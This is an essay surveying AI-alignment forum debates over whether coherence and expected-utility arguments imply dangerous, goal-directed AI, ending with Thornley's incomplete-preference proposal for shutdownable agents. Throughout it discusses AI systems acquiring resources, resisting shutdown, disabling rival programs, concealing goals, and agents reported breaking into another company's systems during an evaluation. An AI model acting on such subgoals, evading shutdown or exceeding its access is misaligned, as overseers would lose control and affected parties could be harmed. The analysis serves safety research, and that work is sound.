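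A commenter doubted that training in episodes would limit what an agent cares about to the current episode. Training searches for network settings that score well, and a network that has learned to value something might value it in later episodes too. Shah replied that training would weed out such a network, because it might spend a whole episode learning things and making money to use afterwards, and so earn no reward. This argument applies to an agent whose long-term plans reduce its reward now, but not to one that scores well in every episode because doing so serves its long-term plans.

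Shah also considered evidence from living things. Humans are intelligent and seem quite goal-directed, but they are a sample of one. Counting animals enlarges the sample, especially since octopuses have a very different evolutionary history and nervous system from ours. But evolution produced all of them by a fairly stupid blind search over a large space. Shah took the evidence as a reason to be wary of building AI by evolutionary search, and as only weak evidence about AI built in other ways.

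The last argument on Shah's list was that goals make a machine predictable. If he played chess against Magnus Carlsen, he could not predict Carlsen's moves, but he could predict that Carlsen would win. He found this a strange reason to build a goal-directed machine, because if the worry is that such machines cause catastrophes, what we could predict is that things will go badly.

A reader added mostly political reasons for building goal-directed machines, which would apply even if such machines were no better at any particular job. People may want a machine with a fixed goal because it can't be corrupted or talked out of its values. Several groups could agree on a mixture of their values and build one agent to pursue it, and they could cooperate more easily if each group could check the agent's goal. People may also trust a machine whose values they can inspect more than one that a distant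 stranger controls.

### Designs without a long-term goal

Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, explained why he had found it hard to imagine any alternative. The writing on AI risk that he read when he entered the field rarely stated the assumption that a superintelligent machine maximizes a utility function. It simply drew conclusions that relied on it, so there was nothing for a reader to question. Once he gave up the assumption, he could list several other models for future systems:

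- A system that follows instructions with common sense. It won't stop its user from giving a new instruction, even though this would prevent it from finishing the current one, because it knows that people don't want to be stopped.
- A corrigible system, meaning roughly one that helps people to correct it and stay in control. Shah took this idea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.
- A collection of limited services, as Drexler had proposed. One service might produce plans to achieve something within an hour, while another carries out the next step and leaves instructions for whichever service comes after it.

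The system that follows instructions can also be described as maximizing a single function, such as carrying out orders without doing anything people would reliably call crazy. Shah didn't want this description, because it invites the reply that a slightly wrong function leads to disaster. He thought that reply would be right about a machine that could maximize any function and had been given this one. But the good behaviour might instead be part of how a machine reasons, and then there would be no function to get slightly wrong. He did not claim to know how to build such a machine, but he thought nobody knew enough to rule it out.

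Wei Dai, another regular participant on the Forum, challenged his example of an agent without a goal, which was one that learns by imitation. If the person it imitates is pursuing a goal, the imitator seems to need the same kind of reasoning, directed at the same goal, to behave like that person in a situation it has never seen. An imitator that can't do this looks more like a tool than an agent.

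Shah's answer relied on the assistant whose aim changes whenever its user's aim changes. Another reader asked what would cause the change, since a network that has finished training on someone who pursues X will presumably keep pursuing X when that person switches to Y. Shah said he had in mind a system that keeps learning from the person and is unsure what they would do. If it came across a kind of resource it had never seen the person handle, it would take the resource if it was confident that the person would, and otherwise watch or ask. Imitation learning at the time did not include this safeguard, and Shah admitted that a system trained that way might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it.

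Another reader pointed out a difference that would matter for safety even if the imitator does reason about goals. Making a person more capable helps them achieve what they want, but making an imitator more capable is only supposed to improve its imitation of the same person with the same abilities.

In the comments on Shah's post, Dai was about equally pessimistic about goal-directed agents and the alternatives. Goal-directed agents are efficient without extra effort, and an existing theory might one day allow researchers to reason rigorously about their safety, whereas nobody knew whether a theory of corrigibility was possible. Other designs must be made both efficient and safe, and competition may push them back towards goals. Designs that keep a human involved also inherit human weaknesses, such as corruption and bad coordination.

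Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, so the alternatives would face weaker competition if the people in charge understood the danger. He accepted the point about human weaknesses more fully. Dai imagined someone who becomes corrupt before anyone can find out what a wiser version of them would choose. Shah agreed that a machine aiming at what idealized humans want might avoid this, and that it was unclear whether a machine without goals could.

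Some participants proposed systems that only answer questions. Steven Byrnes described an oracle that searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and reports its best guess, without considering what the answer will cause. It couldn't manipulate anyone, because manipulation requires predicting the effects of what one says. Byrnes didn't know how to build it. Another reader suggested systems that prove or disprove statements by logic. Shah agreed that these had no goals, but added that someone could ask one which action would maximise a certain function and then carry out the answer. The resulting behaviour would be goal-directed, even though the prover had only proved things.

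### A planner that wants nothing

Vanessa Kosoy, who devised one of the measures of goal-directedness, disagreed with Shah about how far one could separate planning from goals. In a review of his post on coherence, she accepted that the theorems don't give a machine goals. But she took him to be recommending that researchers avoid goal-directed AI, and she thought we might need it to protect ourselves from other people's dangerous AI. That could require very sophisticated long-term plans, perhaps including some that rearrange much of the world. She wrote that the ability to produce such plans is "almost by definition goal-directed behavior".

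Shah denied holding the view she attributed to him, at least by then, and he rejected the definition. He thought an AI could be very good at finding plans that lead to what people want, once people carry them out, without pursuing any of the convergent instrumental subgoals. His example was Google Maps, which searches for the quickest route and tells the driver, who does the driving. It plans, but it doesn't try to get more computers or stop anyone from closing the app.

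A simplified route planner shows why. It has a map with an estimated travel time for each road, and it looks for the sequence of roads with the smallest total. If the routes to the airport take 25, 31 and 40 minutes, it returns the 25-minute route. More computing power might speed up the search, but the planner only compares sequences of roads, so it never looks for ways to get more computing power.

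Kosoy replied that the example was irrelevant for this reason. Google Maps works strictly within a model that its makers gave it. She was talking about generally intelligent agents, which start out knowing little and build sophisticated models of the world for themselves, as people do. Any good enough model will show that resources help with most tasks and that being switched off gets in the way. She thought convergent instrumental subgoals therefore follow from general intelligence. She suspected that even a superhuman AI that solved only mathematical problems would have to build models this way.

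She also thought it made little difference whether a person or the machine carries out the plan. A person who follows a plan without understanding it is effectively an extension of the machine, and one who understands it can check it and then let the machine carry it out.

Kosoy's reply shows why a general planner is more dangerous than a map. But a machine can know that resources are useful without trying to get any, just as Shah's clever twitching robot could know how to change the world without acting on that knowledge. Instrumental subgoals appear only when something selects plans by their results. Planners do this, which is a problem for Shah. If we ask a planner that knows about the whole world, and not just its roads, for the quickest way to the airport, its candidate plans will include closing the motorway to everyone else. It could recommend this without wanting anything, and whoever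 followed the advice would be seizing a resource. Shah said that whether such an AI pursues instrumental subgoals depends on how it finds its plans. That is true, but it means the safety of the design depends entirely on a search method that nobody had described.

Commenters on Shah's post on coherence had a similar disagreement about chess. One reader observed that chess and Go programs had become superhuman, yet none had tried to shut down other programs on the same computer to free up resources. The reader thought a theory that couldn't explain this wasn't very useful. Someone replied that a program searching a tree of chess moves would never shut down other programs, because that isn't a chess move.

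Another commenter then described how a chess program could learn to get other programs shut down. A search that considers many moves uses a lot of memory. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system kills a program to free some, and that may not be the program that caused the shortage. If the chess program survives, it has more memory for the rest of the game, searches more positions and plays better. Training might then reinforce searching very widely early in the game. The program would have no representation of the other programs or of the harm to them. The commenter admitted that AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo, might be unable to detect the benefit, but thought that variants with direct control over their search should be able to.

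This thought experiment resembled a real case. In a tournament of programs playing a version of tic-tac-toe, an evolutionary algorithm learned to create boards so large that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. The sceptical reader thought such stories supported examining a program's details instead of proving theorems about it, since a memory limit would prevent the problem. The examples also suggest that Kosoy's condition may be too strong. The program had no general intelligence or rich model of the world, but it found a way to disable its rivals because its training rewarded only winning.

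### Reflexes that go round in circles

Grace had listed selection, self-reform and competition as ways for agents to become more coherent. *Agency and Coherence* describes how selection could do this for creatures that don't think. Each creature in a population of replicators has a random set of reflexes that turn certain situations into others. Some creatures turn X into Y, Y into Z and Z back into X. Others get somewhere useful, but by a wasteful route. Creatures whose reflexes never undo one another reach favourable situations more often and leave more descendants.

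Suppose a small version has three situations, X, Y and Z, as well as food. Each creature has one reflex for each situation, which turns it into one of the other two or into food. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 kinds of creature. Two cycle through all three situations forever. Nine more can get stuck going back and forth between two situations, whatever their reflex for the third. The other 16 reach food from any starting point, but only one always does so in a single step. If creatures must eat to reproduce, the 11 kinds that can get stuck in a loop will become rarer. If speed matters, the kind that always reaches food in one step will eventually take over.

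No creature here has preferences or compares one thing with another, so the argument avoids the step that troubled Shah. Yudkowsky made a similar point about training in his debate with Ngo, which *Agency and Coherence* quotes. Suppose an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Training that punishes the loss changes one local habit. After many such corrections, the habits fit together, although nothing in the agent checks that they do. Yudkowsky compared this to a long calculation, in which every step can be valid and the result true although nobody has compared each step with all the numbers.

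But this kind of selection makes creatures consistent about what it rewards. In the example, we chose to reward food. If creatures reproduced more the more often they changed their situation, those that circled forever would reproduce the most. Selection also can't act on a reflex that is never triggered, so a creature can have any number of absurd reflexes of that kind.

Coherence can also slow an agent down. A commenter compared an agent that never makes a mistake and takes one unit of time per step with a careless agent that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but takes only 0.99 units. The careless agent completes n steps without a mistake with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 50.5 per cent for 68 steps and just under 50 per cent for 69. On tasks of up to 68 steps, it therefore finishes first more often than not. The commenter added that the calculation no longer applies once coherent agents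 learn to exploit careless ones, but that coherent agents have to evolve first.

In March 2019 Wei Dai asked how Arbital's thesis that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent could be false. Critics had complained that the thesis was true of everything and therefore empty. Dai thought Yudkowsky had never meant it to hold without exception, and Yudkowsky had given it a probability of 85 per cent. Dai suggested three ways it could be false, with a reason why each might not last.

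No training process can cover every situation, and some aren't meant to, so an agent may meet a situation unlike any in its training. Jessica Taylor had pointed out that we should expect a trained policy to act like a rational agent in episodes similar to those it trained on, because otherwise a more rational policy would have scored higher and been selected instead. Her argument gives no reason to expect rational behaviour elsewhere. Dai cautioned that sufficiently varied training might produce an explicit expected-utility maximizer, which would go on maximizing in new situations, and that it could be very hard to predict what it would maximize there. He gave humans as an example.

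Developers may also try to save on computing. Drexler had suggested optimizing AI systems to use little of it as a way to keep them safe, and an agent with limited computing will often do better to tolerate an inconsistency than to spend resources removing it. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so developers would have to keep treating it as expensive for the sake of safety, and the first to stop would gain a large advantage.

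Finally, the developers may not want the agent to be coherent. Peter Eckersley had proposed that an AI unsure about morality should have parts representing different moral theories and choose one at random to make each decision. Dai thought one part might use its turn to rewrite the whole system in its own favour, or several might agree to merge. A theory needs only one turn in which rewriting the system is possible. If it has a one-in-ten chance of making each decision, its chance of getting at least one turn in ten decisions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Competition could also force developers to abandon the design, because inconsistency wastes resources.

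Dai's list turns a claim about rationality into claims about the range of an agent's training, the price of computing and the amount of competition. Evidence can support or undermine these claims, unlike the claim that every agent maximizes some utility function.

### What training rewards

When the argument about Shah's original post resumed in 2026, it was mostly about training. One critic thought Shah's objection had never engaged with the argument. According to the critic, the fruit trader who can be led in a circle is only the theory. In practice, training in almost any reinforcement learning environment with rewards based on later outcomes penalizes strategies that go in circles. Natural selection does the same to organisms, which is why animals mostly behave as if they ranked what they want. The critic granted that one can imagine an agent with an infinitely strong preference for histories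 that contain circular trades, but argued that training would eliminate that preference. As evidence, the critic cited a July 2026 security evaluation during which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The critic thought agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

Suppose we train the fruit trader by giving it one point for every cent it has at the end, as long as it also has an apple. Refusing all three trades earns 100 points, and making all three once earns 97. Training will gradually make refusal more likely, whatever the trader preferred at the start. Suppose instead that the trader works for a fruit exchange, and we give it a point for every trade it completes. Making all three trades now earns three points and refusing earns none, so training will produce a trader that keeps going round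 the cycle for as long as it is allowed to. Both traders are coherent by the standard they were trained on, and only the difference between those standards explains why the first one keeps its money.

A defender of Shah made essentially this point in reply, dividing the argument for danger into two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, for some reason that has to be supplied. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will acquire resources, avoid shutdown and so on. Shah had only insisted that the argument needs the first part, as agents like the twitching robot show. The defender thought the critic had now supplied it, with a good reason. Developers do train AI in ways that make outcomes matter, especially where a program can check the result automatically, for example by testing whether code works. The defender strongly expected future powerful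 AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and the defender thought the remaining gap could be important for making AI safe.

Both sides therefore expected dangerous goals by default. They disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's earlier writings had argued for the claim about outcomes or assumed it. The critic's account also needs a further step, from what training rewards to what the trained system wants. A system need not end up wanting its reward, as Turner had said when he disowned his theorems. Training that rewards having money at the end will remove the habit of trading in circles, but it could leave a desire for money, a dislike of fruit traders or a rule against accepting offers. Each of these would lead to different behaviour in a new setting.

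Developers have a reason to reward outcomes. A writer on LessWrong pointed out that it is usually much easier to judge the state of the world than to judge whether each action was acceptable. An AI that trades shares makes a profit or a loss every day, while the legal system may take years to decide whether a trade was lawful. The writer thought that training an AI to respect constraints might not cost very much. Developers could train one agent to grab whatever it can, then train another to do what the first would do except where this would break a rule. Very naively, this doubles the cost, because it takes two training runs. But someone still has to judge which actions break a rule, and that can be slow, as in the trading example.

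Some participants expected goals about outcomes to prevail even in an AI that starts out caring about other things as well. An AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to give the same wish to any successor it designs. An AI that is averse to committing murder itself has no such reason to pass on its aversion, because a murder committed by its successor isn't one that it commits. The same goes for an AI that rewrites its own code. One commenter compared the aversion to murder to disgust at picking up insects. People who feel that disgust are happy for someone else to pick the insects up, and might even be glad to lose the feeling if it got in their way.

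The reply was that an agent can also pass on to its successors some preferences that aren't about the distant future. An AI that wants you to have power in the end might lock you up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and give it to you later. An AI that wants you to hold power at every moment can't do this, and it has just as much reason to build successors that agree with it. So the argument from successors counts against preferences about what the agent itself does, but not against preferences about how the world goes along the way. The example's proposer called it a toy and did not recommend it as a design.

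Another participant in that discussion thought the reasoning should start from the fact that people will build AI to be useful at certain tasks and to stay useful despite a very wide range of obstacles. In their view, this already rules out most of the strange things an agent could want. Coherence arguments come in only after that, to show that we can reason about the agent as an expected-utility maximizer. The participant had once read Yudkowsky's articles as proving more about AI risk than this, but had come to think that was a misunderstanding.

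### Clever, and a hot mess

If selection for capability also selects for coherence, more capable things should be more coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, tested this by asking people to rank 60 entities, including AI models, animals, plants, people and organizations, by how intelligent or how coherent they thought each one was. He described coherence as how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as an attempt to optimize something, and how far it was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Among AI models, organisms and organizations, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

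The evidence is weak. Only five or six people did each ranking, and they often disagreed about coherence. Only two of five rankers thought GPT-3 was more intelligent than an oak tree. One reader thought the rankings of individual humans, taken separately, gave the pattern little support.

Readers also doubted that the survey had measured the kind of coherence that matters for AI risk. One noted that Sohl-Dickstein himself had put a thermostat in the highly coherent but unintelligent corner of a graph, although it seems to pursue a goal only in a narrow range of surroundings. Another imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty rat can learn to press the lever and the tree can't, but the tree seems more coherent because its behaviour is easier to describe. An amoeba can't undermine itself much because it can't do much, while a human who leaves the window open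 with the heating on could have done better.

The result for organizations could come from how they got onto the list. Suppose that cleverness and coherence are unrelated among companies in general, and that a quarter of companies are both clever and coherent, a quarter are only clever, a quarter are only coherent, and a quarter are neither. A list of well-known companies would probably leave out those that are neither. Half of the clever companies on that list would be coherent, compared with all of the others.

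A critic who plans for AI risk objected that the survey overlooked what developers select for. The critic argued that the classic arguments still work if we replace "intelligence" with general competence, meaning intelligence multiplied by coherence. A brilliant AI that keeps undermining itself would struggle to take over the world, but it would also be hard to sell and might do poorly in training. The critic expected early powerful AI to be about as incoherent as people are. Another reader thought that this would be coherent enough to be dangerous, since humans have never needed perfect consistency to dominate other species.

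A later discussion raised the doubt again without relying on a survey. The writer who began it defined a coherent mind as one that has no conflicting drives and acts for the same purposes at all times. People who want to be more capable earn money, make powerful friends and take courses, while people who want to be more coherent go on long walks to reflect on their lives, or take hallucinogenic mushrooms. If these activities are so different, training a mind to be more capable may not make it more coherent. The writer added that humans and language models both begin by absorbing a huge tangle of habits from others, long before they can reflect on them, and that some people spend their whole lives trying to sort theirs out and accomplish little else.

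One reply was that coherence requires much less than this. You only have to avoid acting in ways that get you less of everything you want, and you may want many different things, including enough rest to avoid burning out. Another was that "Coherency isn't demanded by minds, it's demanded by tasks." A complicated, months-long project requires thousands of actions that all serve the same end, so anything that completes one must be coherent in that respect. The writer who had raised the doubt basically agreed, but distinguished the process that completes a task from the mind that takes part in it. A language model might work single-mindedly on one project and just as single-mindedly on a conflicting one the next day. In that case, it would make more sense to look for dangerous goals in a particular run of the model than in the model itself.

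The same writer thought the behaviour of existing models supported this picture. With few exceptions, they try to carry out the instruction they are given. If they liked completing tasks, one would expect them to look for more, or try to persuade people to give them some, but they don't. Another participant, who had helped to run experiments on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disagreed. The experimenters had removed features of the set-up one at a time to test whether confusion or simple obedience could explain what the models did. The participant concluded that neither was enough, and that the models also had preferences about what happened after the current task.

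They may have been discussing different abilities. Another participant described a test of coherence that doesn't involve long projects. You train a model to deny that it knows who won the 2024 American elections, then see how hard it is for someone else to get the answer out of it. The participant guessed that it would not be very hard and saw no reason why smarter models should do much better. A similar ability would matter to a model trying to hide a goal. The participant agreed that a superintelligent AI would have to stick to its goals for a long time, even when others tried to trick it into emptying its bank account. But it could still fail to keep a secret from someone with complete control over the model and the software around it.

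## Whether avoiding sure losses requires complete preferences

Shah and Grace disagreed about what follows from coherence, but both repeated a premise from Omohundro and Yudkowsky that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts on the forum as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that this premise is false. He challenged completeness, the VNM axiom that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

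### An egg and a wedding album

Completeness can seem too weak an assumption to reject. An agent that has to choose between two options will take one of them. If it always takes the same one, it presumably prefers that option, and if its choice varies, it is presumably indifferent.

Thornley replied that there are two ways to lack a preference. Suppose you can have either of two pots, each containing ten dollar bills. You don't care which, but if someone adds a dollar to one pot, you will take that one. Now suppose the choice is between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You may again have no preference, but you may still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, meaning a lack of preference that can remain after one option is slightly improved.

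No single utility function can represent a gap in preferences. If you have no preference between the egg and the album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that, then a utility function must give the egg, the egg plus a dollar, and the album the same utility. But you prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Several utility functions together can represent the gap. One might give more weight to money and another to sentiment, and the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. Economists have studied incomplete preferences since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann wrote about them.

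### What the theorems assume

Writers on AI had cited several results in support of the premise. Thornley went through them and found that none establishes it.

| Result | Conclusion | Bearing on completeness |
|---|---|---|
| VNM theorem, Savage's theorem | Preferences that obey the axioms fit some utility function | Completeness is one of the axioms |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | None, since they concern beliefs |
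| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | None, since it concerns beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete. In 2007 Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from avoiding losses alone. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness and so assumed that preferences without cycles must form a single ranking. Someone who prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg without one, and has a gap between each of these and the album, has no cycle in their preferences, but the album can't be placed in a single ranking with the other two.

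The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for the VNM axioms in 2022. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so his case for the axioms depends heavily on whether a money pump can support completeness too.

### A rule about options already turned down

A is the egg, A-minus is the egg with a dollar taken away, and B is the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for B and then B for A-minus. The agent might accept both swaps, because it has no preference between the two items in either one. It would then hold A-minus when it could have kept A, so it would have followed a dominated strategy.

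The fruit trader's preferences require it to make every trade, whereas this agent's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. Thornley therefore proposed a rule that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. An agent that has traded the egg (A) for the album (B) will then refuse A-minus and keep the album, which it does not consider worse than the egg.

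Following the rule never forces the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The rule requires it to choose Z, which would go against a preference only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have foreseen this and not turned down X.

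The rule as first worded was too strict. An agent might turn down a guaranteed $10 for a coin flip that pays $30 or nothing, and lose. If someone then offered it $9, the rule would require it to refuse, because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down. After a reader raised a case like this, Thornley limited the rule to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

Thornley also became less sure about assuming that an AI knows in advance which trades it will be offered. An agent that doesn't know can end up with something worse than an option it once had, but complete preferences don't prevent that either. An agent with complete preferences might give up A expecting something better, then find that only A-minus and something worse are available.

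Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because he holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. Once A is gone, taking A-minus instead of B can't be irrational, so the mistake must be giving up A in the first place. He uses this principle to build a money pump that the agent's preferences do force it into. Thornley responded that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI has to predict what a machine will do. That argument doesn't show that advanced machines will ignore the options they have turned down.

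### Whether the agent would object

In the comments under Thornley's post, Yudkowsky offered to complete the argument. Whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped close a cycle. Since the agent had no preference, he wrote, "I don't expect you'll be objecting, right?" This works on an agent that accepts every swap it doesn't dislike, but Thornley's agent would object to the second swap because it remembers the first.

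Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which escapes exploitation because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, doesn't fit expected utility theory and still isn't dominated. Thornley answered that a rock counts as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete, whereas his agent could be arbitrarily powerful. Yudkowsky added that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money. Another reader replied that an agent with a preferential gap between an apple and a banana needn't turn down a banana that comes with $10,000.

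Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the title of the post was wrong, since the theorems exist and are relevant to coherence. He compared it to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because someone can deny the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. He also found completeness "quite reasonable" and asked for a concrete case of a powerful and economically useful system that lacks it. Thornley was willing to let others call the theorems what they liked, but he claimed that no theorem connects failing to maximize expected utility with being liable to pursue a dominated strategy, and that the argument about AI needs such a theorem.

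In reply, Shah proved a small coherence theorem about an agent that has a price for moving between any two possible worlds. If the agent would pay $2 to go from the first world to the second and $3 to go from the second to the third, it must demand at least $5 to return to the first, or someone could profit by taking it around the cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it rules out only cycles. Shah had noted that an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences.

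Shah thought Thornley was repeating an objection from his own 2018 post, that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences. He also thought it normal for an English summary of a theorem to omit some assumptions. Thornley thought this omission mattered, because completeness is part of what coherence arguments are supposed to establish. The two objections overlap, but Thornley's also applies to agents that have preferences. The twitching robot avoids exploitation because it wants nothing, while Thornley's agent wants eggs, albums and dollars and can plan to get them, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

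Other readers objected that decision theory concerns what an agent does, not how it represents its preferences. An agent that has chosen A over B must then refuse to trade A for a slightly worse version of B, as if it preferred A. One participant accepted that after enough varied choices such an agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

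Thornley replied that if outcomes include everything the agent has turned down, some utility function fits its behaviour. But one also fits the behaviour of the trader who goes in circles, so knowing that one fits doesn't help predict what an agent will do. If the agent's preferences are about something narrower, such as ice-cream flavours, an observer can find gaps in them by watching what the agent does when someone improves one of the options.

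### A contract about pizza

In a more constructive reply, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by its own standards if it commits itself to more complete preferences. Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, had argued the opposite in 2019. He had pictured an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can each veto a trade. Nate Soares of MIRI changed Wentworth's mind, and later wrote up an exchange between them as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

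In the example, John and David share a pizza and accept a swap only if both like it. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, because John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. They could agree in advance to give up their vetoes.

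Whether this helps both depends on how likely each offer is. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. There is a 50% chance that someone offers anchovy for mushroom, after which someone is certain to offer pepperoni for anchovy.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 | 1.5 |
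| Both always give up their vetoes | 25% | 0% | 75% | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| John always does, David with probability 1/3 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.25 | 1.75 |

With no vetoes, David is worse off because he loses the anchovy he likes. If he gives up his veto with probability 1/3, the chance of anchovy stays at 50 per cent and a quarter of the probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell generalized this to any case with two options, one better than the other, and a third that has a gap with both, such as the egg, the egg without the dollar and the album. They concluded that a system with such gaps has a reason to close them, and that preferences without them amount to a utility function.

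They presented this as a sketch and listed several problems with it. John and David need the same beliefs about which offers will come. The two also ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, which makes most sense when something else, such as a designer or a training process, sets the preferences beforehand.

Jesse Richardson found a case in which the contract still misses gains. In the pizza version, offers to swap from anchovy to pepperoni come three times as often as offers to swap from mushroom to anchovy, so the contract allows each anchovy-to-pepperoni swap with probability only 1/3. If each offer happens to come once, the pair has a 1/3 chance of moving from mushroom to pepperoni and otherwise misses the improvement.

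Thornley replied that *Why Not Subagents?* considered only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. He agreed that the veto leads to dominated strategies. Suppose an agent holding the egg can swap it for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. Under the veto, it refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar. An agent that looks ahead can make both swaps and get the dollar.

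Another participant later proved a general result for agents that reject any plan if another available plan has a better outcome. In the example, such an agent ends up with the album or the egg plus a dollar, never the plain egg. It has no preference between those two outcomes, so it gains nothing by committing to one of them. Wentworth suspected that such examples work only because they include very few possible trades, but the proof covers decision problems of any size or complexity.

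This disagreement is about what an agent does when it has no preference. A committee with vetoes keeps what it has and would benefit from a contract, while a planner can choose arbitrarily among the plans that aren't worse than others. An agent's preferences alone don't determine which of these it will do, so one also needs to know how it came to make decisions.

### What Wentworth still defended

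In 2024, a LessWrong reader wondered why nobody had properly refuted Thornley. Wentworth replied that Thornley's arguments were "not quite right in a few ways" but close to an important truth. In his view, none of the classic theorems shows that a powerful agent must maximize expected utility in a non-trivial sense. They assume properties that a powerful agent wouldn't obviously have, and a better theorem would need to define a powerful agent mathematically.

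He still thought part of the old argument was sound, and gave a favourite example in which an agent has a fixed utility function but doesn't know which of several worlds it is in. Suppose the agent must pick a coat before it knows the weather. A light coat gives utility 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, a raincoat gives 0 and 8, and a medium coat gives 7 and 6. No other coat is at least as good as the medium one in both kinds of weather, and choosing it maximizes expected utility for any probability of a dry day between 2/9 and 2/3. So to avoid waste, the agent must act as if it had probabilities. But the example assumes the agent has a utility function, so it can't show that the agent's preferences must be complete.

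Wentworth tentatively defined power as the ability to push the world into a relatively small number of states, which he had argued is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. He knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, and thought this was because nobody had done the work. Thornley replied that in the year since his post, no one had disputed that the premise was false. He added that there might be other reasons to expect AI systems trained in the standard way to maximize expected utility.

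### Whether immunity is worth its price

In a 2023 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Adam Bales suspected that a money pump for completeness does succeed if "preferences" means only how an agent is disposed to choose. He thought the argument instead fell short on continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some outcome, a penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. That looks extravagant, but the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss.

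Bales also doubted that advanced AI would avoid every sure loss. Company boards face strong competition but often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although each member's preferences are consistent. Boards presumably keep voting this way because the risk of a sure loss is small or the benefits outweigh it.

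Protection against money pumps does nothing against fraud or threats, and the effort it takes could go into something else. Bales thought an AI might have reason not to give its successor consistent preferences. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the last preference might pay to get A instead of C, which the AI would consider a waste because it prefers C. He expected optimization to push AI systems towards avoiding sure losses mainly in the situations they are likely to meet, without removing every weakness.

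### If Thornley is right

Yudkowsky's prediction that capable agents will look like expected-utility maximizers would then need support beyond the sure-loss arguments. Training might produce complete preferences, or agents might complete their preferences by contract, as Wentworth and Lorell described. Either argument would depend on how particular systems develop.

Part of Grace's conclusion would no longer follow, because her Assistant-Bot could stop overpaying without ever deciding what morning classes are worth. Suppose it has no preference between the $5 gym membership and the $7 one with classes, but isn't indifferent between them either. Once it has turned down the $5 membership, it must refuse the $6 evenings-only deal, which costs more and offers less. The pressure Grace described would still remove cyclic preferences and waste, but it could leave the assistant with preferences that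 no utility function fits.

Shah's position would not need to change. He held that the danger comes from what an AI wants, and an agent with incomplete preferences can still want dangerous things. The owner of the egg and the album, for example, still prefers more dollars to fewer and may strongly prefer not to be switched off.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposed training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they will let people shut them down. Suppose an agent prefers earning $10 to earning $5 when both outcomes have the same shutdown time, either noon or midnight, but has no preference between any noon outcome and any midnight one. It would then have no reason to pay for a later shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* explains that such an agent needs separate rankings for short and long runs. In a single ranking, $5 at noon and $10 at noon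 would both have to rank equal to $10 at midnight, even though the agent prefers $10 at noon to $5 at noon.

Thornley thought safety researchers had missed this option because they believed that coherence arguments ruled it out. Researchers at MIRI had looked for a formula for a shutdownable agent in 2015, and he thought they failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences. Habryka had asked for a useful system with incomplete preferences, and this proposal comes closest to one. Wentworth and Lorell had the same use in mind when they wrote "So much for that idea". If their argument applies to the agent, it will have a reason to form a preference between being shut down at noon and at midnight, and it may then start to care when people switch it off.

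## The positions the participants ended up holding

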